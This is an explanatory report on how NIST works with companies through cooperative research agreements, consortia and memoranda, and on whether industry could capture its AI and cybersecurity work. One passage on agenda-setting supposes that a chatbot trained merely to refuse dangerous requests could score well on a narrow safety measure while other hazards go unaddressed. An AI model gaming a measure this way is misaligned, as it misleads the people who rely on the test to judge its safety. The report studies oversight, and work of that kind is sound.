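# Industry consortia and cooperative research agreements at NIST, and the risk of capture

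## NIST and its ways of working with companies

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. It keeps the national standards that American laboratories and factories use to check their instruments, and it publishes technical guidance on subjects ranging from building fires to encryption. NIST does much of its applied work on cybersecurity and artificial intelligence (AI) jointly with companies from those industries, which sign cooperative agreements and contribute staff, products and expertise. An agency that works this closely with an industry risks capture, in which its work gradually comes to serve the industry instead of the public.

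### What the agency does

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* describes the agency's mission as helping American industry innovate and compete through better measurement methods and work on standards and new technology. NIST sells some of this help. A manufacturer can pay NIST to calibrate an instrument, or buy a standard reference material, which is a sample whose properties NIST has measured and certified. For fiscal year 2026, the agency expected about $24 million from reference materials and $7 million from calibration and testing.

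NIST is also a non-regulatory agency, so it has no general power to license products, inspect companies or fine them. NIST (2023) called its best-known document on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, "a voluntary resource" for organizations that want to manage the risks of their systems. Similarly, private bodies lead in setting technical standards, and NIST supplies measurements and early drafts.

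Others, including purchasing departments, can still make a voluntary document mandatory. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory works with a Canadian agency to check the cryptography in commercial hardware and software that the two governments buy. According to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026), the last 30 of these validations took an average of 348 days. That wait matters financially to vendors with federal customers, whatever NIST's formal powers are.

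### Staff and money

Congress gave NIST $1,847.1 million for fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026. President Trump signed the appropriation on 23 January 2026, as part of an act that, by the count of the Congressional Research Service (2026), gave the whole Commerce Department $11.1 billion. NIST's headline figure overstates what the agency has to spend on its own work. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by two of the agency's officials, break it down as follows, in millions of dollars:

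| | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programs | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| NIST's own buildings | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Earmarks | 0.0 | 663.2 | 0.0 | 274.6 |
| Total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

Earmarks, which are sums that members of Congress direct to particular outside projects, made up 36% of NIST's 2026 budget. The *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT or Committee) Minutes* (2026), the record of a March meeting of the agency's outside advisers, describe them as pass-through funding. NIST hands the money on and, for most of it, gets nothing extra to cover the paperwork. Funding for the laboratories, which do the science, fell by $13.3 million between 2025 and 2026, and both the administration and the House proposed cutting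 it by more than $110 million for 2027.

NIST's laboratory budget for 2026 included $56 million and 93 positions for AI, and $88 million and 199 positions for cybersecurity and privacy. Only $11 million of the AI money was for the unit that tests advanced AI models. For 2027, the administration requested more money for AI and cuts to most other laboratory programs. The new AI research scientists in that request would earn about $144,000 to $169,000 a year.

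NIST's budget submission lists 3,309 positions across the agency in fiscal 2026, down from 3,524 the year before. Neither number includes the semiconductor subsidy program that NIST houses. Kevin Stine, who directs the Information Technology Laboratory, told an advisory board in early 2026 that NIST had lost more than 700 positions since January 2025. His laboratory had lost about 89 people and was down to 289. CyberScoop reported that Stine said the shortage was forcing "a very focused discussion on prioritization", with critical technologies and the administration's priorities at the top.

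Employees are less than half of the people who work at NIST, which has roughly 3,400 employees and 4,100 visiting associates. Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026) cites the agency's website for figures of about 2,800 employees and 3,200 associates at the headquarters in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and another 560 employees and 940 associates in Boulder, Colorado. Not all the associates come from industry; they include graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from partner universities. NIST also depends on outsiders in sensitive areas. In February 2025 the Computer Security Division, the largest division at NIST, had 95 federal employees and 65 contractors and guest researchers, according to a source who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive.

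NIST relies on companies partly because it is short of staff, but also because it cannot compel them to cooperate. Even if Congress doubled its AI budget, NIST would still need a developer's consent to examine an unreleased model, or to see a company's private test questions or its data on how customers use a product. According to slides that NIST (2026) prepared for the March advisory meeting, developers voluntarily give its AI testers access to models before and after release, and waive the terms of service so that the testers can try to break the safeguards. Other partners share proprietary data and private benchmarks, which are standardized tests for AI models. When President Biden's 2023 executive order gave NIST new AI tasks, the agency wrote that it would "rely heavily on engagement with industry and relevant stakeholders" to carry them out.

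### Who pays whom

The legal form of a relationship with NIST settles which way the money runs. These are the main ones:

- Contract: NIST pays a supplier for goods, services or research that NIST has specified.
- Grant: NIST pays a university, company or other body to carry out a project that serves a public purpose.
- Cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA): both sides contribute staff, equipment or data, and the partner may pay NIST, but NIST may not pay the partner.
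- Memorandum of understanding (MOU): normally nobody pays, and the parties write down what each will do for the other.
- Guest researcher: a person works at NIST while another organization employs and usually pays them.

Contracts and grants are a normal part of NIST's budget. The program that covers AI, quantum science and biotechnology planned to spend $13.7 million on research and development contracts in fiscal 2026, and $27.5 million on grants and similar payments. As a paying customer, NIST can write the specification and take its business elsewhere if the work is poor. It has much less leverage over a partner that sends an engineer or gives it access to a model for free. The partner presumably wants something other than a fee, perhaps early knowledge of where a guideline is heading, or a say in it.

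Under CRADAs, companies mostly contribute staff time, software, equipment, data or access to a model rather than money. When NIST wants to work with many organizations on one subject, it forms a consortium, and each member signs its own CRADA with the agency on common terms. A company can also have several of these relationships at once. The types of agreement don't themselves prevent a developer from belonging to a consortium, signing an MOU for model testing and selling software to NIST under a contract.

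### Names and dates

NIST has two long-running ventures in which companies do much of the work. The older is the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) in Rockville, Maryland, which builds example security systems from products that anyone can buy. The other is an AI consortium with several hundred members. NIST set it up alongside a new center for testing AI models, and both have since been renamed.

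- 2012: NIST founded the NCCoE. The state of Maryland and Montgomery County are partners in it, and NIST renewed their agreement for five years in March 2023.
- 1–2 November 2023: the US government announced the US AI Safety Institute, a new unit at NIST, during the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom. A day later NIST called for members for an AI Safety Institute Consortium.
- 8 February 2024: Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched the consortium, which according to NIST had more than 200 members.
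- 3 June 2025: Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a name in which, as MeriTalk pointed out, the word "safety" no longer appears.
- 29 May 2026: NIST renamed the consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and reopened it to new members. It expected work to resume "in earnest" that August.
- Autumn 2026: CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

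In the last name, "super intelligence" means ordinary AI, although the term usually refers to AI that far exceeds human ability. The White House issued an order renaming the technology in September 2026. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reports both the order and a meeting at which technology executives signed a voluntary framework for regulating themselves. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the Secretary of Homeland Security correcting a reporter who said "AI" during a briefing on a nationwide halt to air traffic. By 20 October, NIST was asking for expertise in "Super Intelligence Metrology" (metrology is the science of measurement) on the page where it invites organizations to join the consortium. The consortium itself kept "AI" in its name.

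That change came from the White House, and the 2025 one came from the Commerce Secretary. Such instructions should be considered separately from anything the member companies do, because the two can push NIST in the same direction and look similar from outside.

### The AI consortium and the AI center

People often confuse the consortium with the center, which once shared a name. The center is part of the government and tests American and foreign models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security, such as hacking or help with biological and chemical weapons. It coordinates that testing with the defense, energy and homeland security departments. Companies that want their models tested deal with the center directly, often under an MOU.

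The AI consortium is made up of outside organizations, each with an agreement with NIST. NIST lists companies such as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Boeing and the seed company Beck's Superior Hybrids among the members, along with universities, safety research groups such as Apollo Research, and trade associations such as the Bank Policy Institute. Since the relaunch, members have worked in six task groups on things like draft standards for testing and templates for documenting AI systems. Unlike the center, they do not test models for the government.

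It is now less clear who runs the consortium. In 2024 NIST housed it under the AI Safety Institute, and NIST slides from March 2026 still counted its 290-plus members among CAISI's partnerships. The relaunch announcement two months later does not mention CAISI. It quotes Craig Burkhardt, NIST's deputy director, and presents the consortium as a NIST project. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, direct members to a "NIST Consortium Manager" and to the office that handles NIST's agreements. The center's own web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, does not list the consortium among the center's duties.

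The task groups also suggest that the AI center no longer runs the consortium. One is to build tools for ARIA, a program for assessing the risks and impacts of AI that belongs to the Information Technology Laboratory, not the center. Another works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Most likely, NIST itself now runs the consortium, although none of these documents names a particular laboratory or center as its home. The AI center may well still take part, since a third task group deals with chemical and biological security, which falls within the center's work.

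The center and the consortium are both supposed to be close to industry. The center's page describes it as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research on commercial systems, and the consortium could not function without its members' contributions. Company involvement is therefore not evidence of capture. But a company that trains a model or builds a firewall usually knows more about it than anyone outside, and also has the most to gain from how NIST decides to measure it. NIST needs that knowledge and cannot compel anyone to share it. The risk is that the companies that help NIST will also decide what gets measured and how.

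## What capture means for an agency that makes no binding rules

Economists and political scientists developed the theory of capture for agencies that set prices, license firms and fine them. NIST does none of these things. A definition of capture that fits NIST has to cover an agency that measures and advises, without counting ordinary cooperation with companies as capture.

### From Stigler to a usable test

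Most accounts of capture begin with the Chicago economist George Stigler's 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation". Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves, and that it works mainly to their advantage. A common view before then was that governments regulate to correct market failures, such as monopoly. Most people now associate the idea of regulatory capture with Stigler's article, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase.

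Stigler's explanation depends on how easily each side can organize. Suppose that each year a licensing rule earns five firms $10 million each and costs 50 million consumers a dollar each. The totals are equal, but each firm can afford a lobbyist, while no consumer will give up an afternoon to save a dollar. According to ProMarket (2021), an online publication on economics and policy, Stigler took this point about small groups from the economist Mancur Olson. It also applies to NIST, because a test method may matter a great deal to the few companies that develop the largest AI models and hardly at all to any one person who uses them.

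The weakest part of Stigler's theory is its evidence. He held that researchers should infer a policy's purpose from who gained by it. The economist Roger Noll objected that almost every policy benefits somebody, so a search for winners will nearly always succeed. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that later economists adopted Stigler's shortcut uncritically. A ProMarket critique marking the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article says that he "overclaims".

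Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review distinguishes a narrow sense of capture from a broad one. In the narrow sense, regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them. In the broad sense, which Dickinson (2026) quotes in *Law Proofing the Future*, special interests affect "state intervention in any of its forms". Only the broad sense applies to NIST, since it regulates no one, but that sense is so broad that it would include a vendor getting NIST to correct a typing error.

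Carpenter and Moss offer something stricter. In their definition, capture occurs when the regulated industry, by its own "intent and action", repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore show three things:

1. A model of the public interest that is specific enough for others to dispute and, if it is wrong, to refute.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's.
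3. Deliberate action by the industry in pursuit of the shift, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

This test is demanding, and Carpenter and Moss accept that its requirement of intent will make them miss some real cases, because they think false diagnoses are much more common. One of their examples of a false diagnosis rests on an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would increasingly take the "business and railroad view of things" as it got older. The letter shows only what one interested lawyer expected to happen, but writers have cited it ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission.

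Carpenter and Moss call "regulated industry" a convenient shorthand, since other interests can also capture a regulation. Because NIST makes no binding rules, the definition also needs a broader term than "regulation". Capture then means the lasting diversion of a public body's work from the public interest to an industry's interest, through the industry's own action.

The hardest part is saying what the public interest is. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking for it in statutes, so that capture means a departure, in the industry's favor, from what Congress intended. For NIST's work on AI, the obvious statute is the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It directed NIST to develop a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI, with common definitions of properties such as safety, privacy and fairness. If NIST dropped privacy from the framework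 because companies disliked it, the departure would be easy to show. NIST's general mission is a less useful benchmark because it includes helping American industry compete, so a benefit to a company is not necessarily a loss to the public.

Even when there is a statute, people can disagree about what the public is owed. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* argues that scholars have failed to find an objective way to identify capture because the usual definition includes this normative element.

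Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of a regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation. It is strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or entirely replaced. A series of NIST security guidelines, each slightly too lenient because of vendor pressure, would be weak capture. An example of strong capture would be a test so lenient that buyers who relied on it chose worse products than buyers who had never heard of it.

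### Capture without bribes or threats

Companies can divert an agency's work without offering anyone money or a job. In information capture, which the law professor Wendy Wagner described in a 2010 article, companies send an agency more complex technical material than its staff can properly check. The staff come to depend on the companies to explain it, and groups with less money can't keep up with the discussion, even if none of the material is false. NIST would be especially exposed because it has lost so many people since January 2025. However, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little support for the idea that public comments alone produce this effect.

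James Kwak's chapter on the financial crisis, in Carpenter and Moss's volume, describes cultural capture, in which officials come to see matters as the industry does because they identify with its people, look up to them or know them personally. A NIST engineer who has spent two years building a system alongside a vendor's staff may trust their judgment over an outside critic's.

This form does not always meet the requirement of intent. If the engineer gradually comes to share the vendor's outlook through ordinary daily contact, the vendor did not intend the change, and Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture. It becomes capture if the vendor cultivates the contact in order to change the guideline. The guideline might be the same either way, so the distinction matters more for assigning blame than for deciding whether NIST should guard against the problem.

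Agenda-setting is influence over which questions a body works on, rather than over its answers. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that people exercise power by keeping issues from coming up for decision, as well as by winning decisions. This is hard to detect at a measurement agency, because every test NIST publishes might be accurate and fair while a test that would embarrass companies never gets onto the work plan. The choice of a measure can have the same effect. If NIST measured a chatbot's safety only by how often it refuses dangerous requests, a company could score well by training it to refuse them, without addressing other hazards.

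### What policy experts report

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct study of these channels in AI policy. The researchers held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. Two were with congressional staffers (one current, one former), five with academics or researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, and four with European and British policy specialists. The researchers did not contact anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

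They showed the interviewees a table of ways in which companies can influence policy, and asked which mattered most in AI. The results included:

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems, measures and policies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby in meetings, at events and through trade associations | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or equip researchers whose work reaches officials | 10 |
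| Information management | Withhold information, or release only what helps them | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefit from officials' respect for their expertise or fame | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsor content, co-host events or build ties with journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, hospitality or prestige | 4 |
| Information overload | Send officials more than they can assess | 1 |
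| Procedural obstruction | Delay or disrupt formal processes | 1 |

The only interviewee who mentioned information overload pointed to the many industry comments on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Wei and colleagues call this a possible, limited example. Some of the remarks on agenda-setting are also relevant to a measurement agency. One AI ethics researcher said that companies present demographic diversity in generated text and images as the main goal of AI ethics, when it is a small part of the problem. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue over technical details because they know far more about them than officials do.

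Stigler's followers worried mostly about rules that keep competitors out, but the experts Wei and colleagues questioned were more worried about weak rules or none. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they did not share a single model of the public interest. Most did not think that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that they had.

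The figures count interviews, not acts of influence. The sample was not random, and the table may have prompted some answers. More importantly, an interviewee may know that a company lobbied for a measure but will seldom know whether officials would have chosen it anyway. Interviews therefore can't show whether lobbying caused a decision, which is the hardest part of Carpenter and Moss's test. These interviews also took place just as the AI consortium was starting, and dealt mainly with legislation. They suggest which routes of influence to examine at NIST, but provide little evidence of whether members have used them.

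In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) worked from news articles instead. They identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage has its own bias, since reporters are more likely to notice a lobbying campaign than to notice that nobody proposed a particular benchmark.

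### Influence that is not capture

Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, particularly where it supplies technical expertise that the government lacks. One way to tell whether a company has supplied expertise honestly is to check whether NIST's staff or a university laboratory can reproduce the result, and whether the agency would have accepted the same argument from a competitor. If so, the company has helped NIST do its job, whatever it hoped to gain.

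Interests can also coincide. Banks and their customers both want encryption that works, so a good encryption standard will please the banks. In a similar case from workplace safety, the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large firms already complying with a federal standard on cotton dust had stopped asking for changes to it. He explained that the cost of compliance kept new competitors out. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, broad public support or the general difficulty of changing American policy could equally explain why the standard did not change.

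Direction by elected officials is a different case. Voters elect a president, who appoints a Commerce Secretary, who can tell NIST what to work on. That is a normal way for a democracy to steer an agency, even if an industry likes the result. When Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, the announcement included the line "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). Some AI companies may well have been pleased, but that is not evidence that they caused the change. A critic who calls it capture would need to show that the companies sought the change and that the Secretary acted on their request.

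### Three invented cases

A group at NIST plans a benchmark for how often chatbots reveal personal data from their training. The benchmark needs samples of training data, but no company will supply any, so the group drops it and works on something else.

The public interest is easy to identify here because the 2020 act names privacy, and the work has moved away from it. The companies' intent is less clear. If each company refused because the samples contained trade secrets, this is a gap in NIST's powers rather than capture. It looks much more like capture if the same companies readily supply data for benchmarks on which they do well, and their internal messages show that they withheld these samples to avoid a bad score. Even then, one dropped benchmark would not amount to a lasting diversion, though a series of them could. Outsiders can see only that the benchmark doesn't exist, so they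 can't tell which motive led the companies to refuse.

A vendor's engineer tells NIST that its draft firewall test counts harmless traffic as attacks. NIST's staff repeat the measurement, agree, and correct the test. The vendor's product now gets a better score.

The test has improved, so this is not capture. But suppose the engineer also knew of an error that made the product look better, and didn't report it. NIST's corrections would all be sound, but they would also all favor the vendor. If vendors did this regularly and on purpose, they could capture the test without telling NIST anything false.

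The Commerce Secretary orders NIST to remove a chapter on discrimination from its guide to software used in hiring. Companies that sell such software are delighted.

The Secretary's order moves the guide away from the statute, which mentions fairness. That may be bad policy, but it is political direction. If it turned out that a trade association had persuaded the Secretary to issue the order, there would be a case for capture. That capture would have happened through the Commerce Department, so stricter terms for companies that work with NIST would not have prevented it.

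### Whether a lack of power protects an agency

Someone could accept all of these definitions and still think that NIST is hardly worth capturing. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Companies try to capture an agency because it has power over them or their rivals, which they want to use or to blunt.
2. NIST cannot license, inspect or fine anyone.
3. Anyone who finds a NIST document biased or useless can ignore it.
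4. Companies therefore have little to gain by diverting NIST's work, and the public has little to lose if they succeed.

The more plausible conclusion is that the risk of capture is lower at a body like NIST than at a regulator, not that nobody can capture it.

In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) studied the US AI Safety Institute, which then had about a dozen staff, and its British and Japanese counterparts. None of the three had regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues suggest that it is acceptable for such institutes to work closely with companies if they are transparent, keep to research, standards and cooperation, and leave regulation to other agencies, which they can advise on risks.

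They do not claim that this removes the danger. They report concerns that close ties could distort oversight, especially oversight that rests on voluntary commitments the companies themselves devised, and that voluntary cooperation could reduce the desire for effective regulation. They also give the case for the opposite arrangement, in which one agency has both the expertise and the power, so it can write technically sounder rules.

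Separating the adviser from the regulator protects the public only if the regulator evaluates the advice independently. If the regulator copies the adviser's test into a rule, a company that shaped the test has also shaped the rule, and has done so at a stage with fewer legal checks. A federal agency issuing a binding regulation must normally publish a draft, consider public comments and be ready to defend the result in court. NIST often invites comments on its guidance, but the law generally doesn't require it to follow that procedure for a voluntary document.

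### How voluntary guidance gains force

Federal agencies and some defense contractors can't ignore NIST, so the claim that anyone can is the weakest step in the argument. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires agencies to comply with the information security standards that NIST develops and the Commerce Secretary issues. Defense contracts require contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information to protect it as NIST's Special Publication 800-171 specifies, and to pass the requirement on to subcontractors that handle the same information. A small manufacturer with no agreement with NIST may therefore lose a customer by disregarding the publication.

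Some state laws reward companies that follow NIST's guidance:

- Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a business a defense against certain lawsuits over a data breach if its security program reasonably conforms to a recognized framework. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is on the list. When NIST publishes a revision, businesses that rely on it have a year to catch up.
- The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, provided that it substantially complies with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another recognized framework.

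Neither law forces anyone to follow NIST, and under both, a company that finds NIST's guidance too strict can choose another framework. But both laws give companies a reason to care about what is in the guidance. The Texas law refers to the most recent version of the profile, so NIST can change a company's legal position in Texas by revising the profile, without a vote by the Texas legislature.

Courts can have a similar effect without any such statute. A judge or jury deciding whether a company took reasonable care may look at what well-known guidance recommended. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a much stronger link, in which private bodies authorized by the government would certify AI developers that opted in, and certified developers would be protected from liability when customers misused their models. NIST would not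 be the certifier, but the proposal illustrates how valuable a voluntary standard could become to a company if a legislature attached legal protection to it.

The political importance of an advisory body can also change quickly. Less than a year after Lutnick's announcement, Platformer reported that CAISI would handle the administration's reviews of AI models. Companies therefore had more reason to try to influence the center in 2026 than in 2025.

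Companies may also gain from voluntary work by citing it as a reason not to legislate. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how this can happen with evaluations, the tests that developers and governments use to find out what an AI model can do. Companies present evaluations as rigorous enough to support their own voluntary safety policies, but they also call the science of evaluation "nascent" and conclude that it is too early for detailed laws. Governments and companies then fund more research, which makes evaluations look more authoritative and strengthens the case for relying on voluntary policies. Yew and Judge include government institutes, among them the one at NIST, in this loop because a partnership with a respected agency makes the tests more credible.

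They support the argument with the companies' own statements. In 2023 OpenAI urged the federal government to help develop methods for evaluating risks. In 2024 Anthropic responded to SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models, by saying that the immaturity of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, likewise sees the AI Safety Institute's testing agreements with developers as evidence that companies had persuaded the government to let industry expertise lead regulation. Large parts of the industry then fought SB 1047.

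These statements show that companies made the argument, but not that legislators would have passed stricter laws without NIST's work. Anthropic might also be right that the science is immature. Yew and Judge say they are not arguing that the techniques fail to protect anyone.

Displacement of this kind would not necessarily mean that companies had captured NIST. Its staff could produce accurate evaluations without interference, and companies could still cite the results to a legislature. Showing capture would require evidence that companies had steered the work for that purpose, for example by repeatedly pressing NIST to publish test methods without pass marks so that legislatures could not easily turn them into requirements.

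## The cooperative research and development agreement

The terms of a CRADA determine what a company contributes to NIST's work, what it can take away, and how much the public can find out. They prevent some ways a company could divert NIST's work, but not others.

### What Congress wanted

In the late 1970s, many members of Congress worried that useful inventions were going unused in government laboratories. The Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act of 1980 made it part of those laboratories' job to pass technology on to companies and to state and local governments. In 1986, the Federal Technology Transfer Act amended that law to add the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a joint research agreement that laboratory directors could sign themselves. Schacht (1998), in *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements (CRADAs)*, describes the aim as moving technology,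 knowledge and expertise from government laboratories to the private sector, which would develop and sell the results. Congress extended the CRADA in 1989 to laboratories that contractors run for the government, and in 1996 it guaranteed partners an option on exclusive licenses.

Congress intended companies to earn money from CRADAs, but it was mainly thinking of inventions leaving the laboratory. In NIST's consortia, companies bring products, staff and knowledge into the laboratory, and NIST uses them to write public guidance. Much of the statute deals with patents, and those rules do little to protect the guidance from the companies' influence.

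### What the statute allows

Section 3710a of title 15 of the U.S. Code lets an agency authorize its laboratory directors to sign CRADAs with companies, universities, foundations, individuals, other federal agencies, and state, local or territorial governments. NIST tells applicants that "virtually any organization" may sign. The parties must specify the research, and it must fit the laboratory's mission.

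Both sides may contribute staff, equipment, services, facilities and intellectual property, but only the outside partner may contribute money. Congress did not give a reason in the statute, but the effect is that NIST cannot use a CRADA to buy software or fund a company's research without the competition that normally comes before a contract or a grant.

A partner can pay for all of NIST's work on a project, according to the agency's web page *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009, updated September 2025). The laboratory may use the money to hire people, who do not count toward the agency's staffing limits. This could tempt an agency so short of staff. It could also let companies influence NIST's agenda, because work that they pay for can grow while NIST cuts other work.

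The sums have been small so far. NIST's *Technology Partnerships Office*, a one-page summary for fiscal year 2023, lists $7.7 million in CRADA contributions. The NIST summary for 2025 lists $6.3 million, less than 1% of what Congress gave the laboratories that year. NIST does not say how much of this was cash.

Ownership of an invention depends on who made it. Suppose that NIST and a company develop a temperature sensor under an ordinary CRADA:

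- If the company's engineer invents the sensor alone, the company can keep the patent. In exchange it normally gives the government a free license to use the invention.
- If a NIST employee invents it, alone or with the engineer, the company has an option on an exclusive license for a field that the two sides agreed in advance, such as medical devices. NIST can still license the sensor to carmakers.

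The government can force an exclusive licensee to share such an invention only in exceptional circumstances: unmet health or safety needs, unmet requirements for public use in federal regulations, or a broken promise to manufacture in the United States. Most companies probably don't come to NIST for patents. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Annual Report on Technology Transfer* (2025), NIST had 35 active invention licenses in fiscal 2024, which earned it $66,596.

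The statute also requires laboratory directors to give special consideration to small firms and consortia that include them, and to prefer businesses in the United States that agree to make the resulting products substantially there. If a foreign company or government controls the applicant, the director considers whether that foreign country lets American organizations sign similar agreements. NIST has turned the preference for domestic manufacturing into a requirement. It tells partners that they must make products based on CRADA inventions substantially in the United States if the products are for sale or use there, and that they must also do their share of the research there.

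The secrecy rules depend on where the information came from. If a company gives the laboratory trade secrets or confidential business information, the laboratory may not disclose them, and the U.S. Code sets no time limit. If the joint project produces the information, the director may withhold it for up to five years, but only if it would have counted as confidential had the company supplied it. The director can also exempt it from the Freedom of Information Act. Since 2021, agencies have been able to extend the five-year period to 30 years for technology that takes unusually long to reach the market, such as nuclear technology.

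If NIST staff measured how often a company's prototype failed, and the figure qualified as confidential, NIST could withhold it from buyers for five years, by which time the product might be obsolete. The statute permits this but does not require it, so much depends on what NIST agrees to in each CRADA.

### Contracts, grants and memoranda

A CRADA is easily confused with a "cooperative agreement", which in federal law is close to a grant. NIST's *Federal Laboratory Technology Transfer Fiscal Year 2020* (2022) explains that under a cooperative agreement the agency pays an outside body and also takes a substantial part in the work. The CRADA statute excludes cooperative agreements by name, along with procurement contracts.

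| Instrument | Purpose | Does NIST pay? | Competition | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract | Buy goods or services for the government | Yes | Normally open bidding, with a right to protest | Federal spending database |
| Grant | Support an outside project with a public purpose | Yes | Usually a public call and a review of merit | Federal spending database |
| Cooperative agreement | As for a grant, with NIST taking part | Yes | As for a grant | Federal spending database |
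| CRADA | Joint research | No | None required | NIST must keep a record, but need not publish it |
| Memorandum of understanding | Set out what each side will do | Normally no | None required | No general duty to publish |

When NIST buys something, the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 and the Federal Acquisition Regulation normally require it to advertise and consider every qualified bidder. A supplier that loses can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress. These rules do not cover a CRADA, because NIST isn't buying anything. NIST can choose a partner without advertising, and a rival it turns away generally can't protest unless the CRADA is really a purchase.

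Outsiders also have a harder time finding out about CRADAs than about federal contracts and grants, which anyone can look up to see who received how much. A CRADA involves no federal payment, so it does not appear in the spending database. A journalist or competitor can request a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, but has to know the agreement exists, and NIST can black out the confidential parts.

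Congress set stricter rules for laboratories run by contractors. Under a 1989 law, found in a note to the CRADA statute in the U.S. Code, those laboratories must widely publicize opportunities to participate and account for the income from their agreements. The law does not bind NIST, because the government runs its laboratories directly. NIST still advertises for consortium members in the Federal Register, as it did for the AI consortium in 2023.

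A memorandum of understanding usually imposes even fewer obligations. At the NCCoE, American organizations sign a memorandum to become long-term partners, who advise the center and help it identify new projects, while organizations that supply a product or expertise to one project sign a CRADA (NCCoE, 2026). A company can therefore help choose the center's projects without signing a CRADA.

### One agreement with hundreds of members

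A company that signs an ordinary CRADA can negotiate its terms, as the template in NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018) allows exceptions and changes to the standard ones. NIST could hardly negotiate separately with each of the hundreds of organizations in the AI consortium. Members instead accept common terms, and they sign no agreements with one another.

Under the NCCoE's model consortium CRADA, published in August 2022 (NCCoE, 2022), members' agreements differ only in the details each member enters in an appendix, such as the staff and products it will contribute. If NIST wants to change the terms, it offers every member the same amendment, and it can immediately end the agreement of any member that doesn't sign in time. NIST appoints the consortium's manager and can change the project schedule after consulting the members. Either NIST or the member can end an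 agreement on 30 days' written notice.

Exclusive licenses are difficult to fit into such an arrangement. When a CRADA has several partners, the statute requires the laboratory to offer them options that together add up to one exclusive license. Dividing an invention among 200 companies this way would be very difficult legally. Under the NCCoE model, each member declines its option in advance, and both sides agree to put any inventions in the public domain, although contractors working for NIST may be able to keep the rights to their own inventions. The parties also agree not to give each other proprietary information, so NIST has much less to keep secret.

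Identical terms prevent a large company from bargaining for a private license or a veto over publication that its rivals don't have, but they do not give every member the same influence. A company that contributes five engineers and the product on which the system depends will probably affect more decisions than a member that sends one person to meetings. Its right to leave on 30 days' notice is also a more serious threat.

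### An example: lending a device and an engineer

Suppose a company called Alder makes a device that checks the security of laptops before they can join a network. Alder joins an NCCoE project to build an example system for hospitals, under the terms of the NCCoE's model agreement.

Alder lends the device and an engineer. The engineer installs the device, helps connect it to other members' products and trains NCCoE staff to use it. Alder also supplies the necessary software licenses and demonstration scripts. NIST provides the laboratory, servers and its own staff, while Alder still pays the engineer. The device remains Alder's property, and Alder bears the cost and risk of getting it back at the end. The government is not responsible if somebody breaks it.

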